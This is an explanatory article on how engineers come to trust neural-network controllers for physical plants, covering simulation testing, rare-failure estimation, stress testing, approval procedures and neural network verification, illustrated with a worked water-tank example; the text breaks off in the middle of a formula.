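# How engineers come to trust learned controllers: verification, surrogate models and adoption in steps

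## Learned controllers and what it takes to trust one

A controller steers a physical system towards a desired condition by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Thermostats, autopilots and refinery automation all work this way. For most controllers, an engineer writes the rule that turns a measurement into an adjustment. A learned controller gets its rule from a training procedure, usually in the form of a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces neural networks in control back to the 1960s, but routine use of learned controllers in heavy industry is recent. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller has operated the valves of a distillation column for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control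 Global article that the controller's supplier sponsored.

Engineers can check a hand-written controller by reading its rule, but reading a neural network rarely reveals much about how it will behave. To find out whether they can rely on a learned controller, they test it in simulation, prove mathematical properties of it, build simpler models that imitate it, and give it control of the real system in steps.

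### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system, such as a tank, an aircraft or a fusion plasma, the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as level, speed or temperature. The controller's policy is the rule that turns the measured state into a command to the actuators, such as valves or motors, that act on the plant. Each command changes the state, and the new state determines the next command, so the plant and controller form a closed loop.

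A water tank is enough to show the parts. Let x be the deviation of the water level from its set point, in decimetres, positive when the tank is too full. Once per step the controller issues a command u, which adds water when positive and drains it when negative. The deviation one step later is

x⁺ = x + 0.5u + w

where w is a disturbance, say a customer downstream who draws more or less than expected, and never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The specification, a precise statement of what the controlled system must or must not do, is that |x| ≤ 1 at every step. This specification concerns the water and places no condition on u. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that this is the usual situation: requirements on a controlled system refer to states of the plant, so an examination of the network alone cannot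 settle whether the system meets them.

### Two conventional controllers

The commonest industrial controller is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which Nicolas Minorsky first proposed in 1922. It computes the command from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change:

u = −(P·x + I·S + D·Δx)

Here S is the sum of all deviations so far, Δx is the change since the last step, and P, I and D are constants that an engineer tunes. Without the sum, a constant disturbance would keep the tank's level from returning to the set point. For example, with P = 1 and the other constants at zero, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + w. If the disturbance w stays at +0.1, the deviation settles at 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The sum keeps growing while any deviation remains, which pushes the command further until the deviation is gone. The rate-of-change term damps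 the swings.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates the lowest layer of plant automation but is hard to tune when a process is complex or changes over time. According to Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company behind the Yokkaichi controller, operators still take over from PID by hand when several outside disturbances occur at once or when targets change often.

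Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed formula with a plan. At each step it takes the measured state, uses a model of the plant to predict the outcome of possible command sequences, and selects the one with the lowest penalty among those that respect the limits. It carries out only the first command, then plans again from the next measurement. For the tank, a planner that looks one step ahead might minimise (x + 0.5u)² + 0.25u², where the first term penalises predicted deviation and the second penalises effort. At x = 1, the total penalty is 1 for doing nothing, 1 for a command of −2, and 0.5 for the best command, −1. A realistic planner looks many steps ahead and can also keep the predicted level within 0.9 to leave room for the disturbance.

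Model predictive control (MPC) has a strong theory of stability and handles constraints directly. But it needs a model simple enough to optimise over, and it must compute while the plant runs. For nonlinear plants, the computing time often has no guaranteed upper limit, according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025).

### How training produces a policy

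Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designer chooses a cost for each step, for instance x² + 0.25u² in the tank, and a network with arbitrary initial weights. The training program runs the network in the loop, records states, commands and costs, and changes the weights to lower the expected total ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …, where ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps and γ, at most 1, discounts later ones. Some algorithms estimate directly which change of weights would lower the total. Others first estimate the future cost of each command in each state, then move the policy towards commands with lower estimates. Both kinds need so many trials that most training takes place in a simulator.

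A policy trained in a simulator may inherit the simulator's errors. The difference between the simulated plant and the real one is the simulation gap, which roboticists also call the sim-to-real gap or, as in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), the reality gap. Trainers try to cover it by varying the simulator's parameters at random, assuming that the real plant lies within the range of variation. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the disturbances and parameters in a known equation from structural uncertainty, which concerns whether the equation itself is right. Training the tank's controller against every w between −0.1 and 0.1 addresses the first kind, but doesn't account for a valve that sticks, so that the same command has different effects on different days.

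Imitation starts from a controller that already works, often a slow MPC or a skilled operator. Engineers record the states it encountered and the commands it gave, then train a network to predict the command from the state, which is called behaviour cloning. The appeal is speed, because the MPC can do its heavy planning beforehand and the network can then approximate its answers in a short time with a firm upper limit.

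Engineers are selective about where they want learned controllers. The Yokkaichi team kept PID and conventional advanced control in the loops where they worked well. It chose a column where operators were still adjusting two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold a level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. This choice fits the published comparisons. Reiter and colleagues found that where a good plant model exists, most studies report that MPC beats reinforcement learning, by less than 4% of the cost in two studies and 16% in a third. Claims that reinforcement learning does better come mostly from plants with poor models, in comparisons that left out robust versions of MPC, and from drone racing, where the controllers were tested in real flights. In the simulations in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), constrained MPC did best,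 followed by a well-built PID controller with only three parameters to tune. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) uses reinforcement learning on a simulated industrial benchmark to find good operating parameters, which an ordinary PID controller then uses.

### Why the result is hard to trust

Each part of a hand-written controller usually has a known purpose that engineers can check. If someone chose the integral constant to remove an offset, for example, someone else can test whether it does. A network's weights are harder to check because training adjusts them all together to lower one number, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Tran and Xiang describe the resulting function as too large and nonlinear for traditional verification tools, which is why people mostly treat it as a black box. The number that training lowers may also omit important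 requirements. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not in itself address closed-loop stability, and that its usual way of adding limits enforces them only on average. A controller could meet such a limit and still let a tank overflow one day in a hundred.

A learned controller may also encounter states that its training didn't cover. Networks generalise beyond their training data to some extent, but Reiter and colleagues find hardly any predictability in how they do it, and rare events are especially hard to learn from. Small changes can matter even in familiar conditions, and Everett cites several studies in which slight uncertainties that were absent during training badly degraded a learned policy.

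The loop makes all of this worse, because an error in one command changes the state that determines the next command. Suppose a network imitates the rule u = −x but is always off by 0.1. In the tank, that error adds 0.05 to the level at each step while the loop halves the existing deviation, so the deviation settles at 0.1. If the loop multiplied deviations by 1.1 instead, the same error would produce a deviation of nearly 2.9 decimetres after twenty steps.

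Errors can grow this way even when the plant is naturally stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for constructed plants in which disturbances die away exponentially fast and the experts to imitate are smooth and deterministic. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from recordings alone can then make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which of two plants it is facing, and copying the expert closely enough in one destabilises the other. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the learner does not know the plant's dynamics. The same paper shows that sufficiently varied recordings of a stabilising expert avoid the problem. An engineer who has a decent plant model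 and can start the expert from unusual states is therefore better placed than the worst case suggests, but still cannot judge how the loop will behave from a low error on recorded data.

### Warranted trust and acceptance

People can be satisfied with a controller for good or bad reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue that to trust a system is always to trust it to keep some explicit contract. The system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping that contract, and trust is warranted if this capability causes it. One can test this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the system worse, and measuring again. If trust does not fall, it was unwarranted, even if the system was originally good. (They reserve "trust" for machines to which people attribute intent and use "reliance" for the rest, but the same test applies to both.) For a controller,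 the natural contract is its specification within an operating envelope, the set of conditions under which it is allowed to act. Safety engineers call much the same thing "assurance", which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, while it operates within its defined scope.

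Operators may accept a controller whether or not it deserves their trust. Before the Yokkaichi controller took over, the engineers checked stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. An operator who has set those valves for years would probably object to a bad instruction, so satisfaction is some evidence that the instructions were good. After the 35-day field test in 2022, a manager at JSR, which owned the plant at the time, reported that the work had become less of a burden and that staff found it motivating to have taken on a new technology. Those are good reasons to welcome a controller, but they would apply almost equally to one that performed somewhat worse.

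### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers gather test statistics by running the controller many times, mostly in simulation, and counting how often the closed loop breaks its specification. These statistics can establish the failure rate under the test conditions and which of two controllers does better there. According to Jacovi and Miller's analysis, applying the result to the plant requires assuming that the test cases represent real use, that real use will not drift away from them, and that a good score means the controller keeps its contract. The gap between simulation and the plant makes the first assumption harder to justify. Rare failures are a separate problem because they may not occur during the test.

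A proof covers every state in a set, including those no test visited. It can bound the commands a network will ever issue or the states the closed loop will ever enter, but it holds only if its assumptions are true. A proof about the tank would assume a plant that moves 0.5 decimetres per unit of command and never meets a disturbance above 0.1, so it would not cover the sticking valve. The choice of what to prove also matters. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) warns that analysing the learned component alone may overlook risks from its interaction with the rest of the system.

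Understanding a controller means being able to explain why it issues its commands, perhaps with the help of a simpler model that imitates it. Such an explanation can reveal that a policy scores well for a bad reason, and it helps people predict behaviour in untested situations. *Understanding* (2026) argues that people who accept a risk must understand it well enough to take responsibility for it, and that collected evidence does not amount to such understanding. But an explanation can be clear and wrong, and a correct one helps only people who already know what sound control of that plant looks like. *Trust in AI* (2022) claims in its title that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that black-box interaction is both. That position is harder to defend for a physical plant than for a text classifier, because the interactions engineers would most like to observe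 are close to the plant's limits, where nobody wants to experiment.

An operating record has no simulation gap, because it comes from the plant itself. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption at Yokkaichi after the controller had run the column for almost a year, and Control Global reports that over this period it handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in feedstock. This is more convincing evidence that the controller works there than any simulator could have provided. However, the record does not cover conditions that did not occur, and it grows only as fast as the plant runs. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks also stayed active throughout, so the four uneventful years are evidence about the controller and its safeguards together.

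### A two-neuron controller for the tank

Suppose that training has produced the following network for the tank, with ReLU(z) standing for the larger of z and 0:

u = −1.2·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU term is one neuron. The left one is active when the tank is too full and drains it at 1.2 times the deviation; the right one is active when the level is too low and fills the tank at 0.8 times the deviation. The specification treats high and low levels alike, yet the network corrects high levels 1.5 times as strongly as low ones. Even in a network this small, we can't tell from the weights whether that difference reflects something real in the simulator or is an accident of training.

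The calculation below starts at each edge of the permitted range, with the disturbance pushing the level away from the set point at every step. In the first row, the command is −1.2 × 1 = −1.2, and the next deviation is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5.

| Step | x, too full (w = +0.1) | Command u | x, too low (w = −0.1) | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.56 |
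| 2 | 0.3 | −0.36 | −0.52 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.22 | | −0.412 | |

The level stays within the specification in both runs, and it recovers more slowly from below, as expected from the weaker weight. The runs start from different levels, last only three steps each, and use an equation in place of a real tank.

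## Testing in simulation and searching for failures

A computer can repeat the tank calculation thousands of times with random starting levels and disturbances, and count how often the level leaves the permitted range. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, that limits how often the controller can plausibly fail in that simulator, though it doesn't show that the controller never fails.

### What a clean record supports

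If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, engineers rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The 3,000 clean runs therefore support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, meaning a controller with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

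This limit applies only to one simulator, one mix of scenarios and one version of the controller. An engineer who finds a failure and retrains the network has a new controller and must start the count again. The test is also demanding, because a controller that fails exactly as often as the limit allows will nearly always fail at least once during testing. To have an 80% chance of finishing without a failure, a controller must fail only about one-thirteenth as often as the limit allows.

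Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same formula to automated cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

This case requires the least driving, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. More common events require fewer miles, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving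 alone and need other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing.

Process plants have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one run of a plant lasts eight hours, 3,000 runs without a failure take 1,000 days.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can run many simulations, but most are uneventful, and the failures that matter may be too rare to find even with a fast computer. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for that change.

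Suppose that at each step there is a 0.01 probability that a large customer draws so much water that w = −0.6, well beyond the disturbance of 0.1 assumed earlier. Otherwise, w = 0. When the level is low, the two-neuron controller produces x⁺ = 0.6x + w. Starting from the set point, one surge in demand takes the deviation to −0.6, a second to −0.96 and a third to −1.176, which breaks the specification. A three-step run therefore fails only if all three steps have a surge, which has probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

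Now let the simulator produce surges with probability 0.5. One run in eight fails, and each failure gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator, here (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. The general estimate from N runs is

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the scenario in run i, I is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't, P is the scenario's true probability and q its altered one. In 1,000 runs of the tank the engineer can expect about 125 failures, which gives 125 × 0.000008/1,000, or one in a million again. The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need some 143 million runs to do as well.

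The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered simulator can still produce every failure scenario that could really occur. If an engineer made surges likely in the first two steps but impossible in the third, the tank would never fail and the estimated rate would be zero.

Long runs are also difficult because the weight has a factor for every altered step. After hundreds of such steps, a few runs may have enormous weights and dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes severe inefficiency of this kind when testers generate complex traffic scenarios. One remedy is to alter only a few steps. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) left simulated traffic natural except for sparse hostile manoeuvres, so the factor was 1 everywhere else and the weights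 stayed manageable.

### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

An example of a failure may help an engineer repair a controller more than a failure rate would. Falsification searches for such an example by minimising a numerical margin to the specification. For the tank, the margin of a run is the smallest value of 1 − |x| at any step, which is positive if the level stayed within the range and negative if it didn't. The margin shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing, so an optimisation program can use it to guide the search. A pass-or-fail result would give the program no guidance until it found a failure by chance.

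In the tank example, the program can choose any disturbance between −0.6 and 0.6 at each of three steps. Pushing the level down as hard as possible gives a margin of −0.176, which is a failure. Pushing it up as hard as possible takes the deviation to 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936, for a margin of 0.064. A program that starts with small upward pushes will probably end there and miss the failure on the other side, since any small change from that point increases the margin. Restarting from several places helps. The search also shows that the weaker correction of low levels matters, which was unclear from the weights alone, because upward pushes of this size can never take the level past 1.

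The same approach works with a trained adversary. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, an adversary drives in front of a car run by a learned controller and earns more reward as the time gap between the two cars shrinks. Earlier work with this framework exposed more than 11,000 collisions in learned driving systems.

Searches like these can find failures that are possible but extremely unlikely. In a ten-step run of the tank, the lowest margin comes from ten surges in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable route to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) treats this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner is an adversary that chooses the disturbances and is rewarded both for causing failures and for choosing likely disturbances. The probabilities of the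 disturbances multiply along a run, so their logarithms add up, which suits an algorithm that maximises a sum of rewards. In the tank, the most probable route to failure is three surges at the start, with a probability of one in a million.

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning took less effort than tree search and discovered failures that were more likely to occur. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applied it to controllers that steer by camera, with the adversary disturbing the images. Measuring how close each run came to a failure also helps the adversary. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the adversary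 receives a penalty equal to that distance when a run ends without a failure.

The failure rate includes every possible failure, not just the likeliest one. In ten steps of the tank, 26 different patterns of three surges end outside the specification, so the rate is about 25 in a million rather than one in a million. A search that finds no failures also doesn't support a bound like the 3/n rule, because the program chose its scenarios instead of drawing them from a known mix. The search may also have been narrow. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, observe that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and to cover the rest of the space poorly. Their remedy tracks how often the search has sampled each part of the problem, but they demonstrated it only in a small grid world.

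### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Testers can also use a trained adversary to estimate a failure rate if they correctly weight the failures it causes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for automated cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles behave according to probabilities taken from recorded driving. At each moment, a formula picks the most dangerous of these vehicles, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Training adjusts the network to make the weighted estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible.

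Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this because crashes are so rare that almost all of the training data are uninformative. Feng and colleagues dropped the steps at which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash and linked the remaining ones, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the steps.

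On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million natural runs of 400 metres. Estimating such a rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, or about 190 million runs. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs, and about 91,000 runs were enough, 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was 2,370-fold at a roundabout and 940-fold for trips of 25 kilometres.

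The largest speed-up came from testing a real car on two tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than would have been needed in natural traffic. But Feng and colleagues used simplified models of how the other vehicles behave to keep the number of track tests small, so the factor of about 2,000 is the better guide to what the method achieves with realistic traffic. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so these tests didn't show whether its own sensors would have detected them.

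They also found that the method could underestimate the crash rate when the network gathered its own training data, because the network could miss a type of crash and then never generate it again. They avoided this by gathering all the data with a fixed rule that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

Much of the later work tries to make the simulated traffic more realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) is an open traffic simulator that generates dangerous events, and its developers tried it with the open-source driving software Autoware on a virtual copy of one of the same test tracks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) pairs a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates crash rates, with a separate Driver Licensing Test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how the developers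 calibrate the simulated crashes. They give each kind of human error a probability and use studies of crash causes to estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash. Then they scale the error probabilities until the simulated mix of crashes matches the recorded one as closely as possible. The calculation assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This proportional relationship holds only for small changes, so they repeat the calculation several times. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes the resulting test, which reports the types and severity of crashes as well as their rate.

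### Mapping an operating envelope

Engineers often want to know where a controller works as well as how often. In a recent example, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller in a simulator of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to help people design experiments. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds a hot plasma with magnetic fields. Other learned controllers have already run on real tokamaks.

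Each run starts with a small plasma that touches the inner wall and carries a current of about 41 kiloamperes (kA). The controller has to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma and detach it from the wall. In the resulting "diverted" shape, escaping particles flow to a part of the vessel built to receive them. Every millisecond, the controller adjusts nine groups of magnetic coils and the gas supply. A run lasts at most 1.2 seconds and ends early if the plasma collapses, exceeds an operating limit or strays too far from its targets, for example by more than 50 kA in current.

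Adishchev and colleagues ran one test for each of 1,024 combinations of eleven targets, including current, density, size and details of shape. They chose the combinations with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws.

| Target current | Runs | Formed the diverted shape | Held it at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
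| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

To turn such results into an operating envelope, engineers decide what counts as success, mark each run accordingly and look for a simple boundary between the successes and failures. Adishchev and colleagues counted a run as successful if it formed the diverted shape. They found that the target current I and the plasma's minor radius r, half the width of its cross-section, predicted this best. Success was likely when

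r > 0.20448·I − 37.83

with r in centimetres and I in kiloamperes. Below about 302 kA, every radius in the tested range of 24 to 36 cm satisfies this condition. At 350 kA the radius must exceed 33.7 cm, so only the largest plasmas qualify.

By their own measure, Adishchev and colleagues are right to conclude that everything below 300 kA is reliably reachable, but about a quarter of those runs still lost the plasma or broke a limit before the end. An engineer who needs the shape to last would need a different boundary. The table suggests that current alone would not provide one, since the two lower bands did almost equally well.

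The failures at high current also have two possible explanations, impossible targets or a poor controller, and the test can't distinguish between them. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of these targets are physically or technically out of reach without extra heating. Running a different controller on the same targets would help, because any success would prove that the target was possible.

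The 58% also doesn't show how often the controller would succeed in use, because operators don't choose evenly spaced targets. Even spacing is useful for finding a boundary because it covers rarely visited regions as thoroughly as common ones. If 80% of experiments aimed for the lowest band of currents, 15% for the middle and 5% for the highest, weighting the last column accordingly would give a success rate of 0.80 × 73% + 0.15 × 74% + 0.05 × 28%, or about 71%. If 80% aimed for the highest band and the rest were split equally between the other two, the rate would be only 37%. Both figures assume that targets are evenly spread within each band. To estimate the rate in use, engineers would need a fresh set of runs drawn from the expected mix of experiments.

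### From test results to a decision

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that approves a controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional PID or MPC controller keeps running the plant. They bound how often the procedure approves an unsafe controller, which they call a false go.

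The engineers first write a deployment contract. It specifies the mix of conditions that the controller must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. It also sets the largest acceptable share of failures, which was 5% in the experiments. A run fails if its score drops below 0.8. The score starts at 1 and loses points when the controller breaks limits, performs badly in the worst case or recovers slowly.

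A search program then looks for the boundary between passing and failing conditions. It chooses each simulation by how close the predicted score is to 0.8, how uncertain the prediction is and how likely those conditions are under the contract. A neural network uses a summary of this search to estimate the controller's risk as a number, p̂, between 0 and 1.

This estimate may be too low, so the procedure adds a safety allowance q. To find q, Jang and colleagues took about 500 other trained controllers and ran each one in fresh scenarios from the contract to find out whether it was actually safe. A safe controller gets an error score of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p̂, which is large if the network took it for safe. They sort the scores and set q at the value that about 90% of them do not exceed. The decision is then:

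- approve the controller if p̂ + q is at most 0.05;
- reject it if p̂ is above 0.05;
- abstain in all other cases.

With q = 0.02, for example, the procedure would approve a controller with p̂ = 0.01, abstain at 0.04 and reject at 0.08.

The bound follows from the sorting. If the new controller comes from the same population as the 500, its error score has at most a 10% chance of exceeding q. An unsafe controller that gets approved must have had a p̂ of at most 0.05, so its error score would be at least 0.95, far above q. The chance that a candidate is both unsafe and approved is therefore at most 10%.

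The 10% bound is a share of all candidates, not of the approved ones, so if the procedure approved only 20 candidates out of 100, half of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the bound. A controller that counts as "safe" can still fail in up to one scenario in twenty. If 50 or more of the 500 calibration controllers were unsafe but had a p̂ below 0.95, q would exceed 0.05 and the procedure could not approve any candidates. The procedure is therefore useful only if the population contains few unsafe controllers or the network recognises nearly all of them with high confidence.

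The proof also makes four assumptions:

- The new controller and the calibration controllers are exchangeable, meaning that nothing about how they were selected distinguishes them.
- The scenarios used for calibration are separate from those used in the search and in training the network.
- The network does not change after its training.
- The acceptable share of failures is below one half.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to satisfy. A team that trains fifty controllers and submits its favourite violates it. The calibration controllers in the experiments came from 18 combinations of training settings, each repeated with different random seeds, so they represent one way of producing controllers.

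Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe (3.7% for the paper machine and 5.1% for the chemical plant), and the procedure reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. With the best competing method, 8.6% of the approved controllers were unsafe, and it reached a definite decision in 79.8% of cases. The option to abstain mattered most, since the average share of unsafe controllers rose to 16.4% without it. However, abstaining can replace an uncertain risk with a known one that is not necessarily small, because the conventional controllers were not always safe either. Robust MPC, the type used as the fallback, had a failure figure of 11.2% on the same measure.

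### What the simulation gap does to these figures

Let d be the controller's failure rate on the real plant minus its failure rate in the simulator. After 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, the engineer can claim a real failure rate below 0.1% + d. More such runs reduce the 0.1% but do not change d. For example, if the real valve sometimes sticks and the simulated one never does, no number of simulated runs will show how the controller handles a stuck valve.

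Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to the assumed probabilities, because they are products of small probabilities that engineers seldom know well. If surges in the tank's demand have a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the three-step failure becomes eight times as likely. If the customer's valve tends to stay open for three steps once it opens, the failure rate rises to about 1%, ten thousand times the original estimate. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates agree on average with simulated natural traffic. The rarity of dangerous moments, which makes testing difficult, also makes that traffic hard to simulate accurately. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports that a traffic model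 trained on recorded driving can produce unrealistically high crash rates, because the recordings contain so few of these moments.

A failure found by a search depends less on these probabilities. Engineers can examine the sequence of events, judge whether it could happen on the plant, and sometimes reproduce it safely on real equipment. However, the search can't find failures that the simulator can't produce.

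Adishchev and colleagues assume that their simulator is correct. If it isn't, the boundary on the tokamak map could move in either direction. They say the controller is accurate enough for designing experiments but not yet for controlling a plasma directly.

Jang and colleagues measured, though only in simulation, how the false-go rate changes when conditions differ from the contract. It rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% difference and to 19.4% with a 30% difference. Repeated recalibration lowered the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. They therefore recommend checking the simulator against plant data and running the controller in shadow mode, where it computes commands that are not carried out, before relying on an approval.

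## Proving what the network will output

A neural network verifier is a program that covers every input in a region at once, including those between tested states. The engineer supplies the network, the region and a property that the output should have, and the verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. This needs no simulator, so the simulation gap doesn't affect the result. But the result covers only the network's output, not how the plant responds to it.

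The simple law u = −x drains or fills the tank in proportion to the deviation x. An engineer can work out by hand how the tank behaves under this law, so it would help to know how far the two-neuron network departs from it. If u is now the network's output, the difference is u − (−x), or u + x. Suppose we want to prove that u + x stays between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

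A verifier may prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the property. If it runs out of time or its bounds are too loose, the property remains undecided.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the tank's limit were 0.1 instead of 0.5, x = 1 would be a counterexample, since the command there is −1.2 and u + x is −0.2. Proofs are harder to check, so their value depends on the method that produced them. A method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. A program that answered "undecided" to everything would be sound but useless. A program that tried a thousand inputs and reported a proof when none failed would be unsound.

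### Exact search over ReLU cases

A ReLU neuron has two modes: active, when its input is at least 0, and inactive, when its input is at most 0. Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods for linear programs can then determine whether any input that fits those modes breaks the property. The tank's network has two neurons and therefore four combinations:

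| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Levels that fit | u + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | −0.2x |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 0.2x |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 |

The departure therefore always lies between −0.2 and 0, and the property holds.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of them with *Reluplex*, named after the ReLU and the simplex algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It first ignores the link between each neuron's input and output and looks for values that satisfy only the linear conditions. It then adjusts the neurons whose outputs don't match their inputs, and splits the search into branches for a neuron's two modes only if repeated adjustments fail. If every branch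 ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. In exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Interval and linear bounds

Another approach, which needs less computation, finds limits that the output can't exceed. Interval arithmetic does this by passing ranges through the network one operation at a time. For levels between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so the command lies between −1.2 and 0.8. Adding x gives a range of −2.2 to 1.8 for u + x, which is twenty times as wide as the true range. The lower limit combines a command of −1.2, which occurs only at x = 1, with a level of −1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the command and the level as if they varied independently.

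Linear bounds avoid much of this error by keeping x in the formula. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and continues until only the network's inputs remain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, compare the cost of this procedure to that of computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network.

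For a quantity F and a box in which each input xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to hᵢ, the result is a linear lower bound:

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

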